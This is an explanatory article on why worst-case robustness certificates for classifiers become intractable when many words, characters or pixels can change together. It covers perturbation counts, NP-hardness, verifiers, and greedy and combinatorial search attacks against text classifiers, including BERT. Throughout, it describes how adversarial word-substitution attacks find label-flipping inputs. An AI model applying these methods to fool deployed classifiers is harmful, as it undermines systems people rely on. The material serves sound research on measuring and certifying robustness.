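# Why worst-case robustness guarantees become intractable when many input positions can change at once

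## What does a worst-case robustness guarantee promise?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as texts or images, into a fixed set of classes. A worst-case robustness guarantee is a proof that, for one particular input, no change from a specified set alters the class the program assigns. Researchers want such proofs because neural networks that do well on ordinary test data often fail when someone swaps in a synonym, mistypes a letter or shifts some pixels by an amount no person would notice. They imagine an adversary who chooses the change, usually with full knowledge of the network. The proof has to hold against the adversary's best choice, which can be very hard to find when many parts of the input can change together.

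### A review and its twelve versions

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", and one review is *a warm and funny film*. This review has five positions. A position is any part of the input that can change separately from the rest. Here the positions are words, but in other settings they are characters, pixels or tokens (the word fragments that language models take as input). Suppose the adversary may replace "warm" with "tender", "funny" with "amusing" or "comic", and "film" with "movie", but must leave "a" and "and" unchanged. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, including the original. The review's perturbation set is the set of all versions the adversary may use, which here is these 12.

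All twelve should be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer for each is still "positive". Whoever draws up the lists makes that judgement, not the classifier. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, took each word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart, then used a language model to remove swaps that made the sentence much less plausible. Such a list can still contain mistakes. If it let "funny" become "odd", the guarantee would require the classifier to keep answering "positive" to a review that may no longer deserve it. The guarantee also covers only the inputs in the set, so a proof about word swaps doesn't establish what happens when someone paraphrases the review or adds a sentence to it.

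### The worst version and the average version

A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the correct answer is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the original review, the loss is about 0.05. At a probability of 0.40, the loss is about 0.92 and the answer is wrong. With two classes, the answer becomes wrong once the loss passes 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A cruder measure, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

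Write B(x) for the perturbation set of x. The robust loss is the largest loss anywhere in that set:

robust loss(x, y) = max L(x′, y), over all x′ in B(x)

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right in every allowed version. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines ordinary error as the probability that the classifier is wrong on x, and robust error as the probability that it is wrong on at least one x′ in B(x).

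If the classifier handles eleven of the twelve versions correctly and fails only on *a tender and comic movie*, its robust zero-one loss is still 1, because one failure is enough. In a test set made up entirely of such reviews, accuracy under random changes would be about 92%, but robust accuracy would be zero. Four random draws from the twelve versions would miss the bad one about 71% of the time. Random testing is even less informative for larger sets. With one bad version in a million, a thousand random draws would miss it 99.9% of the time.

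The same maximum appears in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust learning as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max L(θ, x′, y), over all x′ in B(x) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The adversary solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum is small for an input, the loss is small on every allowed version of that input, so no allowed change fools the network. The difficulty is knowing whether a reported value is the maximum.

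### Two adversaries

Two kinds of adversary recur in this literature, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

The list adversary may change every position at once, but it may replace each entry only with one from that position's list. The twelve versions above are the ones this adversary can produce. Jia and colleagues compare it to the standard adversary in image recognition, which may change every pixel by a small amount.

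The budget adversary may change up to k positions of its choice, so the Hamming distance between the original and the changed input, the number of positions in which they differ, is at most k. For pixels this is usually called the L0 distance. In some work the replacements still come from lists. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), for example, allows a few typing errors per sentence, each to a neighbouring key. In other work the adversary may put anything in the chosen positions. That is easier to defend as label-preserving for an image, where a handful of strange pixels rarely changes what the picture shows, than for a five-word review, where a single swap can turn "funny" into "tedious".

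With the lists above, a budget of k = 1 gives five versions of the review, k = 2 gives ten, and k = 3 gives all twelve. The imaginary classifier fails only on a version with three changed words, so it is robust on this review at k = 2 but not at k = 3. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore means little without specifying the perturbation set.

### Attacks from above, certificates from below

We can check twelve versions by running the classifier on each one. A real review can have more versions than any computer could check, so researchers instead find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

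An attack is a search for a version that causes an error. When it succeeds, the matter is closed, since anyone can run the classifier on the version it found. When it fails, there may be no harmful version, or the search may have missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer on a given input. The share of test inputs that are both certified and correct is a lower bound, because the inputs without a certificate may include some that are robust. Hence:

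certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Jia and colleagues used an attack to bound worst-case accuracy from above and certificates to bound it from below, testing on 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection. The attack kept a population of 60 altered reviews and mutated and recombined them for 40 rounds. The certificates came from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. One network, given certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified. Its true worst-case accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.8 points, or eight reviews. A network of the same type, trained instead with data augmentation (adding randomly changed copies to the training data), scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. For 349 of the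 1,000 reviews, the attack found no error in this network's predictions, but interval bound propagation could not rule one out.

A wide gap can come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and the two numbers alone are not enough to determine which. Huang and colleagues could determine it because their sentences were short enough to check exhaustively. Their example *you 've seen them a million times* has 2,951 versions with up to three typing errors. They trained one of their networks adversarially, which means training it at each step on the most damaging changes an attack finds. On sentences from film reviews, this network scored 74.9% under attack, but exhaustive checking put its robust accuracy at 25.8%. The attack had therefore missed a combination of typing errors that caused a misclassification in roughly half of all test sentences. One error that only the exhaustive check found changed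 a single letter, turning "seen" into "sern".

This is one attack on one set of sentences, and attacks in other settings may come much closer to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient-based attack on image classifiers from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the worst losses it reached were all very similar. They took this as good evidence that methods of that type would find nothing much worse, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. Gradients also guide a search better when inputs vary continuously, as pixels do, than when they are discrete, as words are.

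### Sound, complete and relaxed

A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It returns "verified" or "not verified", and two properties describe how far to trust each answer.

A sound verifier never certifies a non-robust input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, includes this requirement in its definition of verification, so the procedure must return "false" if a harmful version of the input exists. The survey also allows a probabilistic variant that may err with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Guarantees based on random sampling take this form. A complete verifier certifies every robust input, given enough time. Neither property is useful alone, since a program that always answers "not verified" is sound and one that always answers "verified" is complete.

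Completeness settles how to read a refusal. From a verifier that is both sound and complete, "not verified" means that a harmful version exists. From one that is only sound, it means that either a harmful version exists or the method was too loose to rule one out. (Readers who turn to the surveys should watch the vocabulary. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) credits complete verifiers with avoiding false positives, and Li and colleagues credit them with avoiding false negatives. They mean the same thing. For one a "positive" is an alarm, for the other it is a certificate.)

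Most sound but incomplete verifiers use a relaxation, which replaces the true set of possibilities with a larger, simpler set whose worst point is easy to bound. Suppose that another classifier has losses between 0.05 and 0.60 on the twelve versions, so it classifies them all correctly. A relaxation might establish, without running each version separately, that every loss lies between 0.02 and 0.66. Because the upper end is below 0.69, the verifier can certify the review. A cruder relaxation might give a range from 0 to 0.90. That range is also correct, but it can't certify the review because it includes losses high enough for an error, which no actual version produces. Li and colleagues regard this trade-off between speed and tightness as the main obstacle in the field.

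### P, NP and NP-hard

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer, and the class NP contains those for which every "yes" has short evidence that such an algorithm can check. "Does some allowed version of this review make the classifier err?" belongs to NP, because a version that does so is itself the evidence. As far as anyone knows, the opposite claim, that no allowed version makes the classifier err, has no comparably short proof in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but this remains unproved, so proving a problem NP-hard shows only that it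 has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Calling a problem NP-hard is a weaker claim than saying it takes exponential time. The stronger claim, made about a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now in dispute. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted it, and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that outside experts had yet to review OpenAI's proof, and that its algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. NP-hardness results would still hold if the hypothesis were refuted. In November both companies published proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily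 důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that this would not settle P versus NP either.

### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

People who call worst-case robustness "intractable" may have any of three problems in mind.

The perturbation set has too many members to list, but that only rules out trying them all. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest route between two cities, even though the number of possible routes is astronomical.

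Finding the exact largest loss in the set is NP-hard for general neural networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The problem concerns a given network and input, so its difficulty does not depend on the training data. Attackers can also face computational limits. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning task in which harmful changes exist, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. A classifier for that task would be safe in practice against such attackers but would still fail a worst-case guarantee, which requires that no harmful change exist, even one that attackers cannot find.

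The training data may hold too few examples to learn a robust classifier, however much computing power is available. Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, one per class. In their setting, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. If an adversary may shift every coordinate by up to a constant ε, the number of examples required grows roughly as ε²√d, and no training method does substantially better. The result depends heavily on how the data is distributed. When the coordinates take only two values, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. *It Is All About Data (2023)*, a later survey, also reports that the extra data needed varies with the distribution.

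Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They prove that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples suffice to identify it, though the procedure may take exponential time. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, since a number of examples proportional to d is enough for their clouds. Robust learning can therefore need many more examples than ordinary learning without needing an impossible number. Bubeck and colleagues also construct a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense and can be learned robustly from a modest amount of data. However, any algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data, as most common training methods do, needs exponentially many queries to learn it robustly. The difficulty is in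 searching for a robust classifier among all possible ones, and it would remain even if someone could instantly compute the worst version of every review.

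## How fast does the number of label-preserving changes grow?

Multiplying the numbers of choices, which gave the twelve versions of *a warm and funny film*, also gives the list adversary's total for a text of any length. If position i has mᵢ choices, counting the original entry, then

number of versions = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

When each of n positions has m choices, the input has mⁿ versions. Ten words with five choices each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, which a computer can still check. Two hundred words have 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰. Each extra word multiplies the count by five, so doubling the length of the text squares the count.

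### What a budget changes

To count the budget adversary's versions with exactly j changes, first choose the j positions, which can happen in C(n, j) = n! / (j!(n − j)!) ways. Each chosen position then has m − 1 replacements, because the original word no longer counts as a choice. Adding up the cases gives

number of versions = sum of C(n, j) × (m − 1)ʲ, for j from 0 to k

For ten words with five choices each and a budget of three, the sum is 1 + 40 + 720 + 7,680 = 8,441, less than a thousandth of the unlimited count. When k = n, the sum equals mⁿ, so the list adversary is a budget adversary with no limit.

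How fast the count grows depends on whether the budget stays fixed as the text gets longer. With a fixed k, growth is polynomial. C(n, j) is never more than nʲ/j!, so the whole sum grows no faster than nᵏ. With k = 3, doubling the length of a long text multiplies the count by about eight. If the budget is instead a share of the text, the count grows exponentially. For example, suppose the adversary may change a fifth of the words, with four replacements for each. Since C(n, k) is at least (n/k)ᵏ, the count is at least 20^(n/5), which is exponential in n like mⁿ, but with a smaller base.

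Versions of a text in which every word has five choices:

| Words in the text | At most 3 changed | At most a fifth changed | Any number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,441 | 761 | 9,765,625 |
| 100 | about 10 million | about 6 × 10³² | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 200 | about 84 million | about 3 × 10⁶⁶ | about 6 × 10¹³⁹ |

Budgets that grow in proportion to the length of the text are common in practice. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) allows an attack to change up to 20% of the words in a film review. With a fixed budget, the number of versions grows only polynomially, but a budget of ten changes in a 200-word text already allows about 2 × 10²² versions.

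### Sizes in real data

In the IMDB film reviews, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ possible word-substitution variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. The median is about what 44 words with five choices each would produce, though the average review has some 230 words. Many words have no acceptable substitute. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 had no neighbour close enough to count. Even so, a machine that classified a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

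For short sentences and small budgets, the formula can be checked against measured counts. In their typing-error experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed each character one possible slip, to an adjacent key, so m = 2. The largest perturbation set among their film-review sentences had 206 members at a budget of one, 21,116 at two and 1,436,026 at three, exactly as the formula predicts for 205 changeable characters. They did not check exhaustively at a budget of four, where the formula gives about 73 million. For news items, where the formula implies that the longest text had 721 changeable characters, they stopped after a budget of two, at 260,282 versions. A budget of three would have required about 62 million. These limits reflect how much computing they were willing to do for a whole test set, and faster hardware would raise the feasible budget by one or so.

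Substituting words in the same film-review sentences produced far fewer versions, at most 49 with one substitution allowed, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. A sentence has fewer words than letters, and many of its words have no synonym on the list.

For images, the number of ways to choose which pixels change is enough to make verification difficult. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) considers images of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. Such an image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, so each additional pixel in this range multiplies the number of sets by more than 100. The number of possible images is larger still, because each changed pixel can take many values. With 256 shades of grey, changing exactly four pixels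 gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ different images. Verifiers for few-pixel changes can check all the values of a chosen set together, so their work depends on the number of sets rather than the number of images.

### Insertions, deletions and single letters

So far every change has replaced one entry with another and kept the length the same. People who write spam or mistype a sentence also add and delete entries. Inserting one word at the front of a text shifts every later word by one place, so a guarantee that covers only replacements no longer applies.

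Such changes are usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Take a 231-word review and a vocabulary of 50,265 words, any of which may appear anywhere. One replacement can produce about 11.6 million different texts. One insertion, in any of the 232 gaps, can produce about 11.7 million more, while one deletion adds at most 231. Allowing all three edits therefore roughly doubles the count for a single change, and the ratio grows as more changes are allowed. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024; a different Huang from the typing-error study) used that vocabulary to compare the set of texts reachable by replacements alone with the set reachable by all three edits. On IMDB reviews, the median set for two replacements held about 10¹⁴ texts, against at least 3 × 10¹⁴ for two edits of any kind. On emails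 from a spam-detection collection, with six changes, the medians were about 3 × 10³⁷ and at least 5 × 10³⁸. These lower bounds are typically too low by about a factor of ten.

Changing characters rather than words increases the count because there are more positions, and each can have more replacements. The sentence *you 've seen them a million times* has 26 letters. If up to three of them can change, it has roughly 3,000 versions when each letter can be replaced only by one adjacent key, and about 41 million when each can be replaced by any of the other 25 letters.

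We have no reason to assume that most texts in these larger sets preserve the label. *CERT-ED* acknowledges that sentiment may depend on a single adjective, whereas the signs of fake news tend to be spread over the whole article. Letting the adversary change many words without changing the correct answer therefore requires building lists of allowed replacements.

### How the lists come about

The standard method starts from word vectors, lists of numbers that place each word in a space based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close together, and closeness alone doesn't identify synonyms. *Counter-fitting*, the method in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), addresses this by moving known antonyms apart and known synonyms together while preserving the rest of the space as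 far as possible.

Alzantot and colleagues took a word's eight nearest neighbours in such a space and dropped any beyond a fixed distance. They then used a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, to rank the remaining candidates in the surrounding sentence, and kept the four best. Their attack replaced the word with whichever of the four moved the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer, then repeated the process on the altered text.

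An attack that can replace a word and then replace the replacement can end up quite far from the original. Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift. When they followed chains of neighbours to the end, "good" and "bad" fell into the same group, along with 19,120 other words. This rules out merging all synonyms into one class as an easy fix. The set of sentences the attack can reach is also hard to describe, because each change can open or close options elsewhere in the sentence.

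They addressed this by fixing every list in advance, relative to the original text, and allowing one replacement per position. A neighbour stays on the list if putting it into the original sentence does not lower the log-probability of the surrounding text, up to six words on each side, by more than 5. With natural logarithms, this allows a replacement to make the passage about 150 times less probable, so the filter is fairly lenient. Fixed lists also make the product formula valid, because the numbers of options would not simply multiply if the options at one position depended on what the adversary had done at another.

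### Harmless one at a time

Fixing the replacement lists keeps each word from drifting, but the whole text can still drift because each check covers only one replacement in an otherwise unchanged sentence. A 200-word text with four possible replacements per word requires 800 such checks. Multiplying the choices together then treats about 10¹⁴⁰ texts as label-preserving on the basis of those checks. Most of these texts differ greatly from the original. Each word has five choices, including the original, so the average version changes 160 of the 200 words.

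Word swaps that each preserve a review's meaning well enough can together change its tone. Take *a gentle film, quietly funny*, and suppose the lists allow "mild" for "gentle", "faintly" for "quietly" and "amusing" for "funny". Any one of these swaps leaves a kind remark, but all three give *a mild film, faintly amusing*, which is no longer clearly praise. Something similar happens in the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, which were produced by an attack limited to their fixed lists. In one hostile review, "the worst writing" of the year became "the toughest writing", and a "bad Christmas movie list" became a "wicked" one. The correct label is officially still "negative", but a reader might take either phrase as a compliment.

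Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked paid judges whether individual word swaps made by four attacks preserved the meaning of the text. For TextFooler, the best of the four, the judges' average rating was above "somewhat agree" for only 24% of the swaps they saw in context. If each swap preserves meaning with probability p, independently of the others, then i swaps all do so with probability pⁱ. Averaging over the number of words each attack had changed, the researchers estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve meaning.

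Even if 99% of swaps were sound, a version with 160 changed words would have only a 20% chance of containing no bad swaps. The formula assumes that swaps are independent, which is a simplification. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too generous, since people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. *Double Perturbation* (2021) offers some support. When annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, it stayed the same for 85% of original texts but only 71% of texts that already contained other substitutions. The sample was only 100 attacks, all of them successful, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

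Other studies seem to point the opposite way. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelling IMDB reviews were only 2% less accurate on altered reviews than on the originals. But when Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked judges whether Alzantot's attack preserved the meaning of IMDB reviews, the average score was 2.70 out of 5, where 4 means "agree" (*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, 2020).

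The two findings are compatible because one concerns meaning and the other concerns the label. A long review repeats its verdict many times, so it can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative. Robustness guarantees need only the label to survive, which is a weaker condition, so the 96–99% figure overstates the damage for this purpose. But the reassuring studies don't show that the full set of changes preserves the label. Alzantot's attack could change at most a fifth of the words, and nobody has asked volunteers to label reviews with four words in five replaced. Short texts also have less repetition to preserve the label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

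Stricter lists admit fewer invalid swaps. When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds this high also exclude swaps that their judges accepted, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that some kinds of invalid substitution are hard to detect from the similarity between word vectors. So a perturbation set built this way contains some texts that deserve a different label and omits many harmless rewordings. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, 2026) still uses word vectors to propose replacements. The number of versions also still grows exponentially when the lists are shorter. With two choices per word instead of five, the original and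 a single trusted synonym, a 200-word text has about 10⁶⁰ versions.

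## When can the worst combination be found without trying them all?

For some classifiers, finding the worst version of a text takes only a few hundred steps, even when the text has 10⁶⁰ possible versions. Whether this is possible depends on how the classifier combines the text's positions.

### One term per position

Suppose a classifier looks up one number for each word, adds the numbers, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Each replacement then shifts the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words. For ten words with five choices each, an adversary can look up all 50 numbers and pick the word with the lowest number at each position. These ten words give the lowest total of all 9,765,625 versions. A text of 200 such words needs 1,000 lookups, although it has about 10¹⁴⁰ versions.

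With a budget of k changes, the adversary finds the largest fall in the score available at each position and takes the k largest of these. No other k positions can lower the score more, because swapping in a position with a smaller fall can't increase the total. Suppose *a warm and funny film* scores 1.45. Replacing "warm" with "tender" lowers the score by 0.3, replacing "funny" lowers it by 0.4 with "amusing" or 1.1 with "comic", and replacing "film" with "movie" lowers it by 0.1. The largest falls per position are therefore 1.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so one change can lower the score by at most 1.1, two by 1.4 and three by 1.5. It takes three changes to push the score below zero, so on this sentence the classifier is robust at k = 2 but fails at k = 3, when the adversary can produce *a tender and comic movie*.

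*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves this rule for perceptrons, which are linear classifiers, with yes-or-no features. In its example, the weights are 3, −5 and −2, and the input has the first and third features switched on. Switching on the second feature lowers the score by 5 and switching off the first lowers it by 3, but switching off the third raises it by 2. The adversary therefore changes the second feature, then the first, and never the third, however many changes are allowed.

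The terms can also be nonlinear. A decision stump compares one coordinate with one threshold, and a boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many stumps. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) groups the stumps by coordinate, which gives one term per coordinate. When each coordinate can shift independently by up to a fixed amount, the method finds the exact worst case for T stumps in time proportional to T log T.

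How the budget measures changes does matter. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact checking of the same ensembles is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP, when the coordinates share a limit on the total size of the change. The adversary then faces the knapsack problem of fitting the most valuable items into a limited space. For example, the limit might be 10, with one available change of size 6 that lowers the score by 7 and two of size 5 that lower it by 5 each. Making the change with the largest effect first leaves no room for another, but the two smaller changes fit together and lower the score by 10. A budget that counts changed positions avoids this conflict because every change uses the same amount of it.

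### Changes that matter only together

Networks with hidden layers don't, in general, add one term per word. Most use a function such as ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a small network for the same review:

score = 1 − 1.5 × ReLU(t + c − 1) − 0.2 × v

Here t is 1 if "tender" replaces "warm", c is 1 if "comic" replaces "funny", and v is 1 if "movie" replaces "film". Each is otherwise 0, and "amusing" has no effect.

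| Changes | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | positive |
| "tender" | 1.0 | positive |
| "comic" | 1.0 | positive |
| "movie" | 0.8 | positive |
| "tender" and "movie" | 0.8 | positive |
| "comic" and "movie" | 0.8 | positive |
| "tender" and "comic" | −0.5 | negative |
| all three | −0.7 | negative |

The changes "tender" and "comic" have no effect individually, but together they cause an error. A search that makes up to two changes, one at a time, first picks "movie", the only single change with any effect. Neither remaining change then lowers the score further, so the search ends at 0.8 and misses the error. Testing every pair would find it, but a 200-word text with four possible replacements per word has 318,400 pairs. If the error needed three particular changes, the search would have to cover about 84 million triples.

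One hidden unit could respond to only one of the 9,765,625 versions in the ten-word example. Someone who can only run the classifier might have to try nearly all of them to find it, but someone who can read the weights could find it at once by choosing, at each position, the word that most increases the unit's input. Choosing each word separately can fail when the score depends on several units that conflict. If one unit lowers the score when "tender" appears with "comic", and another when "movie" appears with "amusing", the worst replacement for "funny" depends on how the adversary changes the other words. With many units there can be many such conflicts, and finding the worst combination is NP-hard in general.

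Some models are easy to search even though their features interact. In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which question comes next, so the effect of one feature depends on others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* finds the fewest changes that alter a tree's answer by working back from its end points. An end point has a count of zero if its answer differs from the original, and infinity if it doesn't. At each question, working upward, the algorithm keeps the smaller of two totals: the count on the branch that matches the input, and the count on the other branch plus one for the changed feature. One comparison per question is enough, provided that no path tests the same feature twice.

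Large language models may also have fewer important interactions than their size suggests. *SPEX* (2025), a method for explaining their outputs, relies on the observation that a few interactions often determine the output. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs less computation, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to learn interactions among up to five of 100 inputs, for which there are some 10 billion possibilities. This is useful for explanation but doesn't produce a certificate, because the method fits a simpler function to the model, and a function that fits well overall can still miss a rare combination that changes the answer.

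### Diminishing returns and greedy search

Changes can also overlap without reinforcing one another. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, define f(S) as the highest value that the attacker's objective can reach when only the positions in the set S may change. The objective could be the probability of a wrong class or the fall in the correct score. The gain from a position is the amount by which f rises when that position joins the set. The function f is submodular if gains never grow as the set grows. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any position i outside B:

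f(A with i added) − f(A) ≥ f(B with i added) − f(B)

An objective has diminishing returns, for example, if it depends only on the strongest of several warning signs in a text. Once one replacement has produced a strong sign, another of equal strength adds nothing.

The greedy algorithm starts with no changes, adds the position with the largest gain, recalculates the gains and repeats until it has used the budget. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 that if f is submodular and never falls as the set grows, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise. Here f never falls, because an adversary who may change a position may also leave it unchanged.

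To prove this, let R be the largest rise that any k positions can achieve. At every step, adding all the positions in the best set would close the remaining gap to R. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. Greedy search picks a position at least as good, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × R, which is less than R/e, or about 37% of R.

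For a 200-word text and a budget of ten, this takes fewer than 2,000 evaluations of f, compared with about 2 × 10²² versions of the text when each word has five choices. But each evaluation of f must itself maximise over replacements. If S has ten positions with five choices each, finding f(S) by enumeration takes 9,765,625 runs of the classifier. Practical attacks usually keep the replacements already chosen and try new ones only at the next position. The result can be lower than f(S), and the 63% guarantee then no longer follows from this proof.

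### Text networks with proven diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. One is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state, in this case a single number. The weight that carries the state forward and the weight that turns it into an output must both be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning its slope never increases. Raising the state at one word then moves later steps towards flatter parts of the curve, where further changes have less effect. ReLU is not concave across zero, and two other common activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid, are concave only for positive inputs.

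The maximisation inside f is easy for this network because the best replacement at each position is the one that raises the state most. Greedy search is unnecessary, though, because a higher state never leads to a lower output. It is enough to record the highest state reachable after each word for each number of changes used so far. For 200 words and a budget of ten changes, that means about 2,200 values, and the last of them gives the exact worst case. This method would work even without the concavity condition.

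The other classifier is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response, and takes a weighted sum of these responses. Lei and colleagues omit dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and the final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. They require that windows don't overlap, that the final weights are non-negative, that the activation function is non-decreasing, and that no replacement lowers any filter's response.

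Those conditions are not quite enough, as two small counterexamples show (neither is from the paper). In one, a filter covers two words and computes the same ReLU as the "tender" and "comic" network. Changing either word alone leaves the filter's response at 0, but changing both raises it to 1, so the second change adds more than the first.

The other has one-word windows but more than one replacement for a word. Suppose three filters start at zero and each has a final weight of 1. One replacement for the first word produces responses of (2, 2, 0) and another produces (0, 0, 3). The second word's only replacement produces (2, 0, 0), and the third word's only replacement produces (0, 2, 0). If only the first word may change, the best total is 4, and allowing the third to change as well raises it to 5. If the first and second may change, the best total is also 5, but allowing the third to change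 as well raises it to 7. The gain from the third word grows from 1 to 2 because, once the second word can change, the attacker does better with a different replacement for the first word.

The theorem holds for one-word windows with a single replacement per word. In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked networks far from this case, with three-word windows or 512 hidden units and up to 15 candidate replacements per word.

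### Gains measured in real classifiers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, measured the effect of word substitutions on BERT, a widely used language model, after training it to classify IMDB reviews. In one review, a single substitution raised the probability of the wrong class by 2.92 millionths. After another word was replaced with "cinema", the same substitution raised it by 4.77 millionths, 63% more. They also tested 100 texts from each of three collections, using a different classifier for each collection, and found that the objective was submodular for only one of the 300 texts.

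Whether changes appear to interact depends partly on the scale of measurement. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes a linear classifier with two inputs, where each change shifts the score by the same amount but the logarithmic loss rises by 0.57 with the first change and by a further 1.43 with the second. The worst case is still trivial to find, because the loss always rises as the score falls. The probability of a wrong class also rises faster and faster with its score until the probability reaches 50%, so gains can grow even in a purely additive classifier. The count of one in 300 therefore can't show how common real interactions are.

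In the BERT example, the two words reinforce each other even after accounting for this objection. The gain still grows on a logarithmic scale, from 0.113 to 0.165, and that scale follows the score almost exactly for such small probabilities.

Better searches also find errors that simpler ones miss. Lei and colleagues compared three attacks on a convolutional network that classified Yelp reviews, allowing each to change up to 20% of the words. An attack that treated the classifier as additive, using its gradient at the original text, succeeded on 9.1% of reviews. Greedy search, which changed one word at a time, succeeded on 45.0%, and a search that tried combinations of up to five words at each step succeeded on 55.9%. Interactions between words may explain some of the last increase, but Lei and colleagues also point to dropout, which they had left on during the attacks and which adds noise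 that can hide the effect of a single word.

Liu and colleagues found that greedy search consistently did worse than a local search that can also undo or exchange earlier replacements. Against BERT on one set of film reviews, TextFooler's usual method, which ranks words by importance and then replaces them in turn, succeeded on 78.6% of texts. Local search succeeded on 92.9% with the same replacement lists, but it ran the classifier nearly five times as often.

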